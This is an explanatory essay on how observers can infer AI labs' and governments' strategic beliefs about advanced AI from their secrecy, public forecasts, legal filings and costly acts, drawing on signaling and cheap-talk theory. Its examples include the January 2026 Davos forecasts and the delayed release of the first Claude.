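# Costly signals and cheap talk: inferring strategic beliefs about AI from behavior

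## What it means to infer a belief from an action

AI companies and governments make large claims about what artificial intelligence will become, and outsiders try to infer from their behavior which of those claims they believe. Intelligence analysts draw similar inferences from troop movements, and investors from share sales by a firm's directors. Economists, biologists and political scientists have developed theories of such inferences, mostly under the name of signaling. These inferences are about what an actor expects, not whether the expectation is correct, since a company may sincerely prepare for a machine that is never built.

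Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have stopped publishing their methods. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The criteria changed and more companies were added between those years, which may explain part of the drop. Another part comes from developers disclosing less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

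Outsiders can't tell from a lab's secrecy alone what its leaders believe. They may think its methods could be used to build a weapon that would let its owner dominate the world. They may think AI is a good business and not want to help competitors, or they may fear lawsuits over training data. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts that the Financial Times reported the competitive motive when Google DeepMind put a six-month embargo on some papers.

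### Two views of what AI will do

A strategic belief is how an actor expects advanced AI to affect power, security and wealth. On the superweapon view, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI may gain decisive power over everyone else. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) will have a decisive military advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write of a superweapon and a strategic monopoly on power.

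The prize is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to hold that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the reasoning that advanced AI will produce new weapons, possibly including cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and that the leader's advantage will at some point become large enough to be permanent. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, but an actor can still believe it is.

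The general-purpose view is that AI resembles electricity or computing, whose advantages spread gradually through wide use. Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. As Wellisz (2024) summarizes it in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding argues that nations rise more by adopting such technologies across many sectors than by dominating a few leading industries. People who hold this view can still think AI matters in war. *Engines of power* traces how electricity changed armed forces through communications, fortifications, transport and weapon control, and by raising the industrial output that supported them. But there was no single moment when one country had electricity and the others had lost.

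Many people hold a mixture of these views. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* grants that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) would bring military advantages, but argues that these are easy to overstate and that the gains from being first are smaller than one would expect. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask separately whether superintelligence is coming and whether rivals could quickly copy it, two questions that the superweapon view treats as one. Someone who answers yes to both expects enormous change but only a short-lived lead.

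Organizations complicate the inference because a lab's founders, lawyers and sales staff may expect quite different things. "The lab believes" is shorthand for the expectation that guided whoever made the decision.

### Belief, preference and intention

A belief is an expectation about the world, a preference is what an actor would like to happen, and an intention is what it plans to do. Most signaling theory concerns preferences and intentions. A brief on AI and costly signals from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, opens with the question of how policymakers can "credibly reveal and assess intentions". Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their analysis, rivals try to detect how much the United States would want to exploit a decisive advantage if it had one. Theorists call this kind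 of hidden trait a state's "type".

What a government wants is a preference. Patell and Guest note that before a rival considers what the United States wants, it might doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, or whether the United States is on track to get one. A government's own answers to those two questions are strategic beliefs, which can change while its preferences stay the same. A peaceable government may be convinced that a superweapon is coming while an aggressive one dismisses the idea.

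The theory can still help with beliefs. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) uses the term "mental proof" for any observable action that people take to certify an unobservable fact about their minds, including their beliefs, values and intentions. In the paper's account of signaling, a rational actor does only what it expects to benefit from on balance, so a costly action proves that the expected benefit exceeded the cost. But the expected benefit depends on both how likely the actor thinks an outcome is and how much it wants that outcome. A government that thinks the superweapon is only modestly likely but badly wants dominance may fund the same program as one that is sure of the weapon and only wants to avoid being dominated. To infer a government's belief from the program, an observer must already have some idea of what that government wants.

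Much of the relevant behavior is not meant to communicate anything. The CSET brief notes that not all signals are intentional. A lab that stops publishing is probably not trying to announce what it expects, but observers still draw conclusions from its silence.

### Who draws the inference, and what a mistake costs

Rival governments are the observers with the most at stake. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military writers understood AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. The research found that these writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A foreign government could therefore use a publication policy that a lab adopted for product reasons to estimate what Washington expects. Regulators want to know whether a lab's warnings are sincere before they write rules based on them. Investors want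 to know the same about its forecasts, and the public wants to know whether the people in charge take their own predictions seriously.

An observer can mistakenly attribute the superweapon view to an actor that does not hold it. If a rival wrongly concludes that Washington expects a decisive weapon and is building one, it may see a threat to its survival. In the worst case that Patell and Guest consider, this perception leads to preventive war, even if the weapon was never feasible. Short of war, the rival may develop AI more recklessly to keep pace.

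The opposite mistake is to overlook a belief that exists. The Wire China recounts that an AGI lead over China was reportedly part of the motive for the Biden administration's semiconductor export controls. An analyst in Beijing who took the controls for ordinary trade protection would have missed this. Washington could misread China in the same way. Sullivan and Feldman make "is China truly racing for the frontier?" one of the three questions American strategy depends on, and they warn that a strategy built on wrong assumptions will waste resources and that the United States could lose its lead as a result.

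False alarms and missed believers seldom do equal harm, so the confidence an observer needs before acting depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed believer does four, acting is worthwhile once the probability of belief exceeds 1/(1+4), or 20%. If the harms are reversed, the threshold is 80%. A regulator deciding whether to ask a lab some questions is in the first situation, while a general staff weighing a preventive strike needs at least the 80% of the second, or well above it.

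### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The rule then reads:

odds after seeing the action = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the action is if the actor holds the belief, divided by how probable it is if the actor does not.

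Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab holds the superweapon view and, for simplicity, a 70% chance that it holds the general-purpose view. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The lab then stops publishing. The observer estimates that a lab would do this with probability 0.9 if it held the superweapon view and 0.8 if it held the general-purpose view. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Multiplying the initial odds of 0.43 by this ratio gives 0.48, which raises the probability that the lab holds the superweapon view from 30% to about 33%.

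Counting labs gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such labs, 300 hold the superweapon view, and 270 of those go quiet. The other 700 hold the general-purpose view, and 560 of those go quiet. So only 270 of the 830 quiet labs hold the superweapon view.

If a believer performs an act with probability 0.3 and anyone else performs it with probability 0.03, the likelihood ratio is 10. Observing the act raises the odds of belief to about 4.3 and the probability to about 81%. In the headcount, 90 believers and 21 others perform the act. It is strong evidence even though most believers don't perform it, because hardly anyone else does. Wojtowicz and DeDeo similarly argue that an action is diagnostic of knowledge when someone without that knowledge would be unlikely to perform it.

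The top of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the act given the belief, cannot exceed 1. For the ratio to reach 10, the act must therefore have a probability of 0.1 or less without the belief, however urgently the belief would call for it. How dramatic the act looks does not affect the ratio. Armed guards around an AI company's data center are weak evidence of the belief if banks guard their data centers the same way. Economists use "separation" for the informative extreme, where believers and pretenders act differently, and "pooling" for the uninformative extreme, where they act alike.

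Observers who agree on a ratio can still reach different conclusions. After the act with ratio 10, an observer who started at 10% would reach about 53%, while the first observer reached 81%. The absence of an act can also be informative, even when the act itself is weak evidence. In the figures above, a lab keeps publishing with probability 0.1 if it holds the superweapon view and 0.2 if it does not. The ratio is 0.5, so continued openness would lower the first observer's estimate from 30% to about 18%, a much bigger change than secrecy produced in the other direction.

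### Confounds

A confound is a motive, other than the belief, that would produce the same action. It raises the probability that the actor would take the action without holding the belief, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

The figure of 0.8 for secrecy could arise if three quarters of labs with the general-purpose view have a product lead worth protecting and 95% of those go quiet, while 35% of the rest go quiet for other reasons. The total is then 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. If the observer learns that this particular lab has no product lead, the 0.8 falls to 0.35. If a believer in the same position would still go quiet with probability 0.9, the ratio becomes about 2.6 and the estimate rises from 30% to 52%. Secrecy is now much stronger evidence of the belief because the observer has ruled out one other motive. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was in roughly this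 position in 1942, when he noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. They were academics with reputations to gain from papers and no product to protect.

China's conduct is harder to interpret. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese firms are concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and robotics, and calls this a "fundamentally different bet" on how AI will shape the future. But it also says that American chip controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete on computing power, so even a Chinese lab that fully expected a superweapon would have to use computing power sparingly. Efficient models are therefore weak evidence of what their makers expect. State support for robotics is somewhat better evidence, since a chip shortage does not compel it, although a manufacturing country might want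 robots either way.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* examines policy documents and industry behavior and concludes nearly the opposite, that Beijing regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. Part of its evidence is a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty, but he has a commercial interest in saying so. Even a large Chinese training run would leave some doubt about what Beijing believes. Sullivan and Feldman describe a scenario in which China is not racing but occasionally builds a large model, partly to spur the United States to concentrate on the frontier.

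### Evidence with a common cause

Observers who have several acts to go on can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the acts are independent given the belief. This means that among labs that hold the belief, and also among labs that do not, having done one of the acts makes a lab no more likely to do another. Three independent acts with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 27, which would raise the estimate from 30% to 92%. If a single motive produced all three, the second and third may add no evidence, which would leave the combined ratio at 3 and the estimate at 56%.

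The observer should take the acts in order and estimate how probable each one was given the earlier ones. Suppose a lab has stopped publishing and now restricts what outside testers may reveal. The observer should compare believers and non-believers that had already stopped publishing. If both groups would nearly always take the second step, its ratio is close to 1, whatever it would have been alone. If the acts overlap only partly as evidence, the result falls in between. For example, ratios of 3, 1.5 and 1.5 multiply to 6.75, which gives an estimate of 74%.

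Recent evidence of secrecy among the labs overlaps in this way. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. The DeepMind embargo that Nolan describes had a similar reported purpose. Because the companies share this commercial pressure, an observer who treats the two episodes as separate signs of a superweapon view is largely counting that pressure twice. Similarly, the falling scores that Wan and colleagues report partly reflect the same missing disclosures that Stanford HAI lists. An act that trade secrecy would discourage, such as turning away paying customers, would add more evidence of a superweapon view than another restriction of the same kind.

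## Cheap talk: what statements alone can show

Much of what outsiders hear about a lab's expectations comes from speeches and interviews. Economists call most of this cheap talk, meaning statements whose speakers lose nothing by making them, even if they are false. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define it as talk that does not directly affect payoffs. It can still affect them indirectly, because a listener who believes a statement may invest, regulate or change jobs.

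In their running example, a company, Rayco, must give a worker, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job. Rayco wants to match the job to her ability, which only she knows. Suppose Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high, 1 from the undemanding job if it is low, and 0 from a mismatch. She then has no reason to lie, so she states her ability and Rayco believes her. Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally would get 2 from it even with low ability. She will claim high ability whatever the truth, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and Rayco learns nothing from it.

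Cheap talk is informative when a misled listener would do something that hurts the speaker too, but it is worthless when the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth. For example, a lab chief has little to gain from misleading her own safety staff about when to expect a dangerous model, but she may have a lot to gain from misleading investors about it. Farrell and Rabin reject both the common view that cheap talk is always worthless and the opposite view that communication reliably leads to efficient results.

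### Why a biased speaker can only be vague

Most speakers share some of their listeners' interests but not all. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such a speaker, who knows a number that the listener does not. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone, the speaker reports only which interval the number lies in.

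A small example shows why. Suppose a lab chief privately rates how far advanced AI will shift power, from 0 for an ordinary product to 10 for a decisive weapon, and listeners initially consider every value equally likely. The listeners want to estimate her rating accurately, but she wants their estimate to be 1 point too high, perhaps because excitement helps her raise money. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the listeners' estimate and the estimate that side prefers. The 0-to-10 scale is invented, but the mathematics is the standard case that *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through on a scale from 0 to 1.

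Exact figures can't reliably show what a chief believes. If listeners took them at face value, a chief who believed 4 would say 5. If listeners learned to subtract 1, she would say 6, and she could keep raising her figure to offset whatever they subtracted.

Suppose instead that she has only two messages, "modest" and "huge", with a dividing line at c. Listeners who hear "modest" estimate the middle of the lower range, c/2, and those who hear "huge" estimate (c + 10)/2. A chief whose belief is exactly c would like an estimate of c + 1. For the line to hold, she must be indifferent between the messages, so the two estimates must be equally far from c + 1:

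(c + 1) − c/2 = (c + 10)/2 − (c + 1)

The solution is c = 3, so listeners estimate 1.5 when they hear "modest" and 6.5 when they hear "huge". A chief who believes 2 would like them to think 3. She tells the truth because "modest" leaves their estimate only 1.5 points below that, while "huge", the only exaggeration available to her, would put it 3.5 points above.

A third message would not help. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 4 points, so three ranges would need more than 12 points on a 10-point scale. If the bias were half a point, three ranges would fit, with dividing lines at about 1.3 and 4.7. If the bias were 2.5 points or more, not even two would fit, so her talk would convey nothing.

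With a bias of 1, talk reduces the listeners' average squared error from 8.3 to 3.1. They learn much more from "modest", which places the chief's belief within a range of 3 points, than from "huge", which places it within a range of 7. A chief at 9, who holds the superweapon view, and a chief at 5, who thinks AI resembles electricity, both say "huge", so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Rival governments and regulators mostly want to distinguish these two views, but hearing "huge" only lets them rule out chiefs below 3.

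Cheap talk also always has a possible equilibrium in which nothing is communicated, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, she has no reason to make it depend on her ability, and if it doesn't depend on her ability, Rayco is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when interests match and both sides share a language. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Something close to babbling could still develop between AI labs and a jaded public. If readers dismiss every forecast as marketing, a lab's chief loses nothing by forecasting carelessly, and her careless forecasts then give readers good reason to dismiss them.

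Even a speaker who always wants the same reaction can sometimes inform listeners by making a comparison. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and does not care which good it is. Praising both goods would tell the buyer nothing, but if the seller names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller would gain nothing by naming the worse one. Similarly, a chief who wants AI to seem imminent might be believable about whether programming or biology will be automated first. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. A lab that sells coding tools has such a preference.

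### One statement, several audiences

A lab chief at a conference speaks to investors, regulators and possible recruits at once. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a speaker whose message reaches two listeners, each of whom acts on it. The speaker's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two listeners. Public talk can be honest if the speaker's total gain from telling the truth instead of lying, added across both listeners, is not negative in either state of the world.

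Below are some invented figures for a chief who knows whether AGI is near. The third audience is an addition to the original model.

| Audience | Gain from honesty if AGI is near | Gain from honesty if AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | +3 | −2 |
| Regulators | −1 | +3 |
| Investors and regulators together | +2 | +1 |
| Recruits | +1 | −2 |
| All three together | +3 | −1 |

In private, the chief would always tell investors that AGI is near and regulators that it is far off, to avoid new rules, so neither group could believe her. If she speaks to both at once, a lie that pleases one group hurts her more with the other, so she does best to tell the truth, whatever it is. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high bond rating from credit analysts and low wage demands from its union. But if the audience also includes recruits who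 want to work on something momentous, honesty about a distant AGI leaves her 1 point worse off overall, so she would say that AGI is near whatever she believed.

One audience's presence can also keep a speaker honest with another audience, or prevent honest communication that would have been possible in private. Farrell and Gibbons call the second effect subversion. They describe a firm that would tell the capital market the truth in private but would always try to discourage a rival from entering its market. The rival can learn something from the firm's public statements if the firm cares most about raising capital, but the capital market learns nothing from them if the firm cares most about deterring the rival.

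Audiences discipline a lab chief only if they reward opposite claims. A government that wants to win an AI race may reward a lab for saying that AGI is near, and some rules may suit a large lab better than its smaller competitors. In either case, the regulators' +3 could turn negative, and every audience would then reward the same claim.

The two-state model may also be too favorable to public statements, because in it a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allowed for three types of speaker and found cases where talk is informative in private but never credible in public. A closed briefing for officials might therefore reveal more than a keynote speech.

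In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the original theory on 48 Princeton students. Across ten comparisons between private and public talk, senders behaved as predicted in all ten and receivers in eight. Receivers focused on their own relationship with the sender and partly overlooked the other listener, although this error tended to fade with practice. An investor makes the same mistake by considering only what a lab chief wants from investors and ignoring the chief's other audiences.

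### Davos, January 2026

In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, shared a stage at Davos. Both see their own labs' models before the public does. According to the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript, Amodei said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer than that". Hassabis kept his forecast from a year earlier, a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and described his timeline as five to ten years. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Hassabis as saying current systems are "nowhere near" AGI.

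News reports can omit a speaker's hedges. In the joint session, Amodei said that models "might be" six to 12 months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do. Kahn summarized Amodei's Davos remarks as saying that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

Part of the gap between the two forecasts comes from definitions. Hassabis told a later audience that AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and in the session with Amodei he also included robotics. Amodei's benchmark was the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. They also disagreed about how fast AI will progress. Amodei expects models that write code and do AI research to speed up the development of their successors, which people in the field call closing the loop. He thought the difference in timelines came down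 to how fast this happens. Hassabis thought one or two ingredients might still be missing, and that the need for experiments would slow progress in the natural sciences.

The forecasts also suit the speakers' businesses. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that Anthropic was raising money at the time and that, unlike Hassabis, Amodei ran an independent company. Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta to found a company with a different approach, said at Davos that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. Business interests may shape such forecasts, but people's beliefs about AI can also affect where they choose to work. Kahn reports that Meta's exclusive focus on language models contributed to LeCun's decision to leave.

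The two forecasts may not be equally strong evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that a CEO expects AGI within two years. A CEO who is raising money might forecast "one to two years" with probability 0.9 if he believes it and 0.6 if he does not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the observer's estimate rises to 39%. A CEO with the same incentive to exaggerate might say "five to ten years" with probability 0.1 if he privately expects AGI within two years and 0.5 if he does not. That ratio is 0.2, so the estimate falls to 8%. But Hassabis may have no such incentive. If Google would rather sound calm in front of regulators, the probability that he says "five to ten years" while expecting AGI within two might be 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the estimate would fall only to 20%.

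We can't infer a strategic belief from either date, since AGI could arrive early without bringing a lasting lead. Minton Beddoes asked whether AI would be winner-takes-all or a "normal technology" in which followers can compete. Hassabis said he definitely did not expect a normal technology, but he called it an unknown whether the loop would fully close. Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which comes close to stating the superweapon view outright. However, an American lab with Chinese competitors would have a commercial reason to oppose chip sales even if it thought AI was more like electricity.

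Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of their model, but it may have mattered here. Amodei had previously forecast Nobel-level models by 2026 or 2027, and Minton Beddoes began by asking whether he stood by that. Putting a date on a forecast puts the forecaster's reputation at a little more risk, because people can check whether it came true.

### When the law punishes falsehood

Courts can impose a much heavier penalty than embarrassment. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. In an amended version of November 10, the company wrote that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such acceleration.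 The company based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or an omission that made it misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable, although they have a defense if they investigated with reasonable care. Liability depends on the text when the registration takes effect. The cover of Anthropic's October filing postpones that date until a further amendment or an SEC decision, so the company could still correct its draft.

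The law is more lenient about forecasts, since an honest forecast can turn out to be wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forward-looking statements if meaningful warnings accompany them, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. This protection excludes initial public offerings, so companies going public rely on a similar doctrine that judges developed, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

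In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it does not sincerely hold that opinion or omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would need. This helps an observer infer beliefs, because the law punishes a company for professing an expectation it does not have. If Anthropic's leaders privately expected no acceleration, they would be taking a legal risk by announcing that they expected it, and a lawsuit could bring their internal messages into court.

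But investors who lose money sue over risks that a company left out or played down, and seldom over risks that never materialized. Specific warnings also help protect the company's forecasts, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Suppose a company that expects rapid acceleration would mention it as a risk with probability 0.95, and one that does not would mention it with probability 0.6. The ratio is about 1.6, so a mention raises an initial 30% estimate that the company expects rapid acceleration to only 40%. Anthropic's sentence is stronger evidence than a routine warning because it reports a conclusion the company had reached rather than a possibility. If a company that does not expect rapid acceleration would write such a sentence with probability 0.3, the same 30% rises to 58%.

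Investors might also welcome the conclusion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies closing the loop as the core business plan and reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. The threshold statement can therefore serve as a progress report as well as a warning. Mowshowitz also found that the October filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". The legal incentive to disclose risks evidently did not lead Anthropic to stress every risk equally, perhaps because it also wanted to look like a normal company. The threshold also concerns the speed of research, and a company could sincerely expect its research to accelerate without holding the superweapon view.

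Securities law also restricts what companies can say before an offering. When Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft, it published the notice under Rule 135, which allows only a few basic facts about a planned offering. A company's reticence at such a time is therefore weak evidence of what it believes.

### Talk combined with costly acts

A speaker can also give something up to be believed. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested this in *Money talks?* with 220 participants in Amsterdam. Each sender saw a random number from 0 to 10, sent a receiver any number in that range, and could also give up points in view of the receiver. The receiver then chose a number. The payoffs were like those of the lab chief and her listeners, with a bias of 1, 2 or 4 points depending on the group. In theory, senders could reveal their exact numbers if those with higher numbers gave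 up enough points that nobody with a lower number would copy them. With a bias of 1, a sender whose number was 8 would have to give up 16 points.

Most senders preferred free messages. They exaggerated, but they still revealed more than the Crawford–Sobel model predicts, and receivers learned to correct for the exaggeration. Messages became less effective as the bias grew. In the last 20 rounds, the correlation between the message and the receiver's choice was 0.94 with a bias of 1, 0.82 with a bias of 2 and 0.45 with a bias of 4.

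Many senders with lower numbers were already claiming 10, so senders with high numbers had trouble standing out. Some of them gave up points, though far fewer than full revelation would require. Senders who gave up points exaggerated less, and receivers discounted their messages less, so the messages and the sacrificed points reinforced each other. Giving up points raised a sender's own earnings only when the number was high. In the best-fitting model, people find lying itself unpleasant, and they seemed to mind it less when their interests were further from the receiver's.

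AI executives who forecast superintelligence within a few years are much like senders who have already said 10. They have no stronger words to use, so an observer has to look at what they are willing to give up. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) summarizes other experiments, in which some receivers trusted biased messages too much and others discounted them too heavily. De Haan and colleagues' participants learned the true number after every round and could look up their group's recent results, which helped receivers work out how far to discount a message. People who follow AI labs get much less feedback. They may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right, and even then they will not know whether the speaker believed it.

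## Costly signals: when cost separates believers from pretenders

A costly signal is an action meant to be seen, whose cost is worth bearing for an actor who holds a belief but not for one who pretends to. Even when the cost is large, observers need to know whether a pretender would have borne it too.

### What the cost has to do

The economist Michael Spence worked out the condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with schooling as the costly act. In his example, employers pay 2 to workers they think are able and 1 to everyone else, but they can't observe ability. Schooling takes able workers half as much effort as others, and Spence assumed that it makes nobody more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has completed y units of schooling. Enrolling would raise any worker's pay by 1, but the effort would be y for a less able worker and y/2 for an able one. Less able workers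 would therefore enroll only if y is below 1, and able workers only if y is below 2, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If employers required 0.8, everybody would enroll, and if they required 2.5, nobody would, so in both cases they would learn nothing about ability.

When the belief is about AI, believers and pretenders usually differ in what they expect a costly act to achieve. In an example with invented figures, a lab has finished a model and would lose $1 billion in sales by delaying its release. A believer thinks immediate release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the firm $200 billion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so the believer delays even if nobody notices. A pretender sees no such danger and delays only if a reputation for caution is worth more than $1 billion, perhaps because regulators would then leave it alone. Only the believer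 delays if that reputation is worth $0.5 billion, but both delay if it is worth $1.5 billion.

The delay costs $1 billion in either case, so observers have to measure the cost net of what credibility is worth. Let C be the cost of the act, R the value of the reputation it earns, and H the harm that a believer expects it to prevent. The act separates believers from pretenders when

R < C < R + H

If the reputation is worth $0.5 billion, any delay that costs between $0.5 billion and $2.5 billion separates believers from pretenders. If it is worth $1.5 billion, the range is $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion, so a sincere lab would have to hold its model back for longer. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes the same point about states, that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but not necessarily to an honest one. The believer in the example profits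 from the delay, but that doesn't make the delay weaker evidence.

These figures assume that the reputation is a fixed reward, but observers learn nothing from an act that every lab performs. Suppose instead that the reputation is worth $1.5 billion if observers are certain that the lab is a believer, and proportionally less if they are less sure. Observers start out 30% confident, and a lab that releases immediately earns no reputation. If every pretender delayed, observers would stay at 30%, the reputation would be worth only $0.45 billion, and pretending would not pay. If no pretender delayed, the reputation would be worth the full $1.5 billion and pretending would pay. Pretenders have no reason to switch when about 21% of them delay. A delay then raises observers' confidence to 67%, which makes the reputation worth $1 billion, the same as the cost of the delay to a pretender. The likelihood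 ratio is about 4.7, so a delay is good evidence that a lab is a believer, but it falls far short of separating the two groups perfectly.

A delay does not show that the lab is confident of disaster, either. With a fixed reputation gain of $0.5 billion, a lab would delay if it saw more than a 0.25% chance of the $200 billion loss. Outsiders may also overestimate the cost of the delay. If the model has faults that would have delayed it anyway, the lab loses almost nothing by announcing that it is waiting for safety reasons.

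### Four ways to pay

The political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal that a state can send when it threatens war. It can sink costs, by spending something now that it will not get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to face a penalty later if it backs down. A leader who promises on television to defend an ally ties her hands, because voters may punish her if she breaks the promise.

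Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether it depends on what the sender does later. Quek calls the other two possible combinations installment costs and reducible costs. The table gives an AI example of each.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The final cost depends on what the sender does later |
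|---|---|---|
| Payment now | Sunk costs: a lab scraps a finished model that it considers dangerous | Reducible costs: a lab builds a heavily guarded data center, which earns back its price only if the lab goes on to train models worth guarding |
| Payment later | Installment costs: a lab signs a five-year contract for outside inspections | Tied hands: a lab publicly promises to stop training if its safeguards fall short |

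Most real signals combine several of these. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country. The construction is a sunk cost. The upkeep, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for one base in Europe, is an installment cost. Installments are less certain than sunk costs because the sender might stop paying, so it may also have to tie its hands, for instance with a contract that penalizes early withdrawal.

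Reducible costs work by reducing the harm the sender would suffer from carrying out the threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This would have made a war less painful, though it did not improve the odds of winning one. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received that report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. The nearest equivalent for a belief is a preparation that is useful only if the belief is true.

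Fearon and Quek wrote about resolve, a state's willingness to fight. The October 2023 CSET brief on AI and costly signals, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies all four mechanisms to intentions about AI. Governments and companies can tie their hands by publicly committing to test their models. They can sink costs in testing facilities, or pay in installments for long-term verification of AI systems and for tools that track the chips in data centers. The brief's examples of reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine.

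Some of these would be weak evidence of what the sender expects from AI. A lab that regards AI as an ordinary product may also want interpretable models, because they are easier to repair and to sell to cautious customers. A government may want to track chips to enforce trade rules. These side benefits lower a pretender's net cost in the inequality, sometimes to below zero.

### The delay of the first Claude

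The best-known example in the brief's case study on language models is the first version of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner interpreted the delay as a costly signal. In their view, Anthropic gave up potential revenue to show that it wanted to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked among competitors. They classified the lost revenue as an installment cost, which makes sense because the loss grew with each month of delay.

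This interpretation satisfies Spence's condition only if a lab without such concerns would have released the model sooner. In early 2022 Anthropic was about a year old and had no commercial product, and hardly anyone knew how many people would want a chatbot. The decision can only reflect the cost Anthropic expected at the time, not the very high cost apparent in hindsight. Outsiders also learned about much of the delay afterward, from Anthropic's own account, and had to take the company's word for its reasons. This brings back some of the problems of cheap talk.

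A sincere delay may also reveal little about later conduct. Yoder points out that a rising state may cooperate while it is weak and others can punish it, so its early cooperation is a poor guide to what it will do once it is strong. Patell and Guest add that a sender's aims can change, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. Anthropic's position has changed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz recalls that he and many others had the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. By April 2026 he considered its models very clearly at the frontier.

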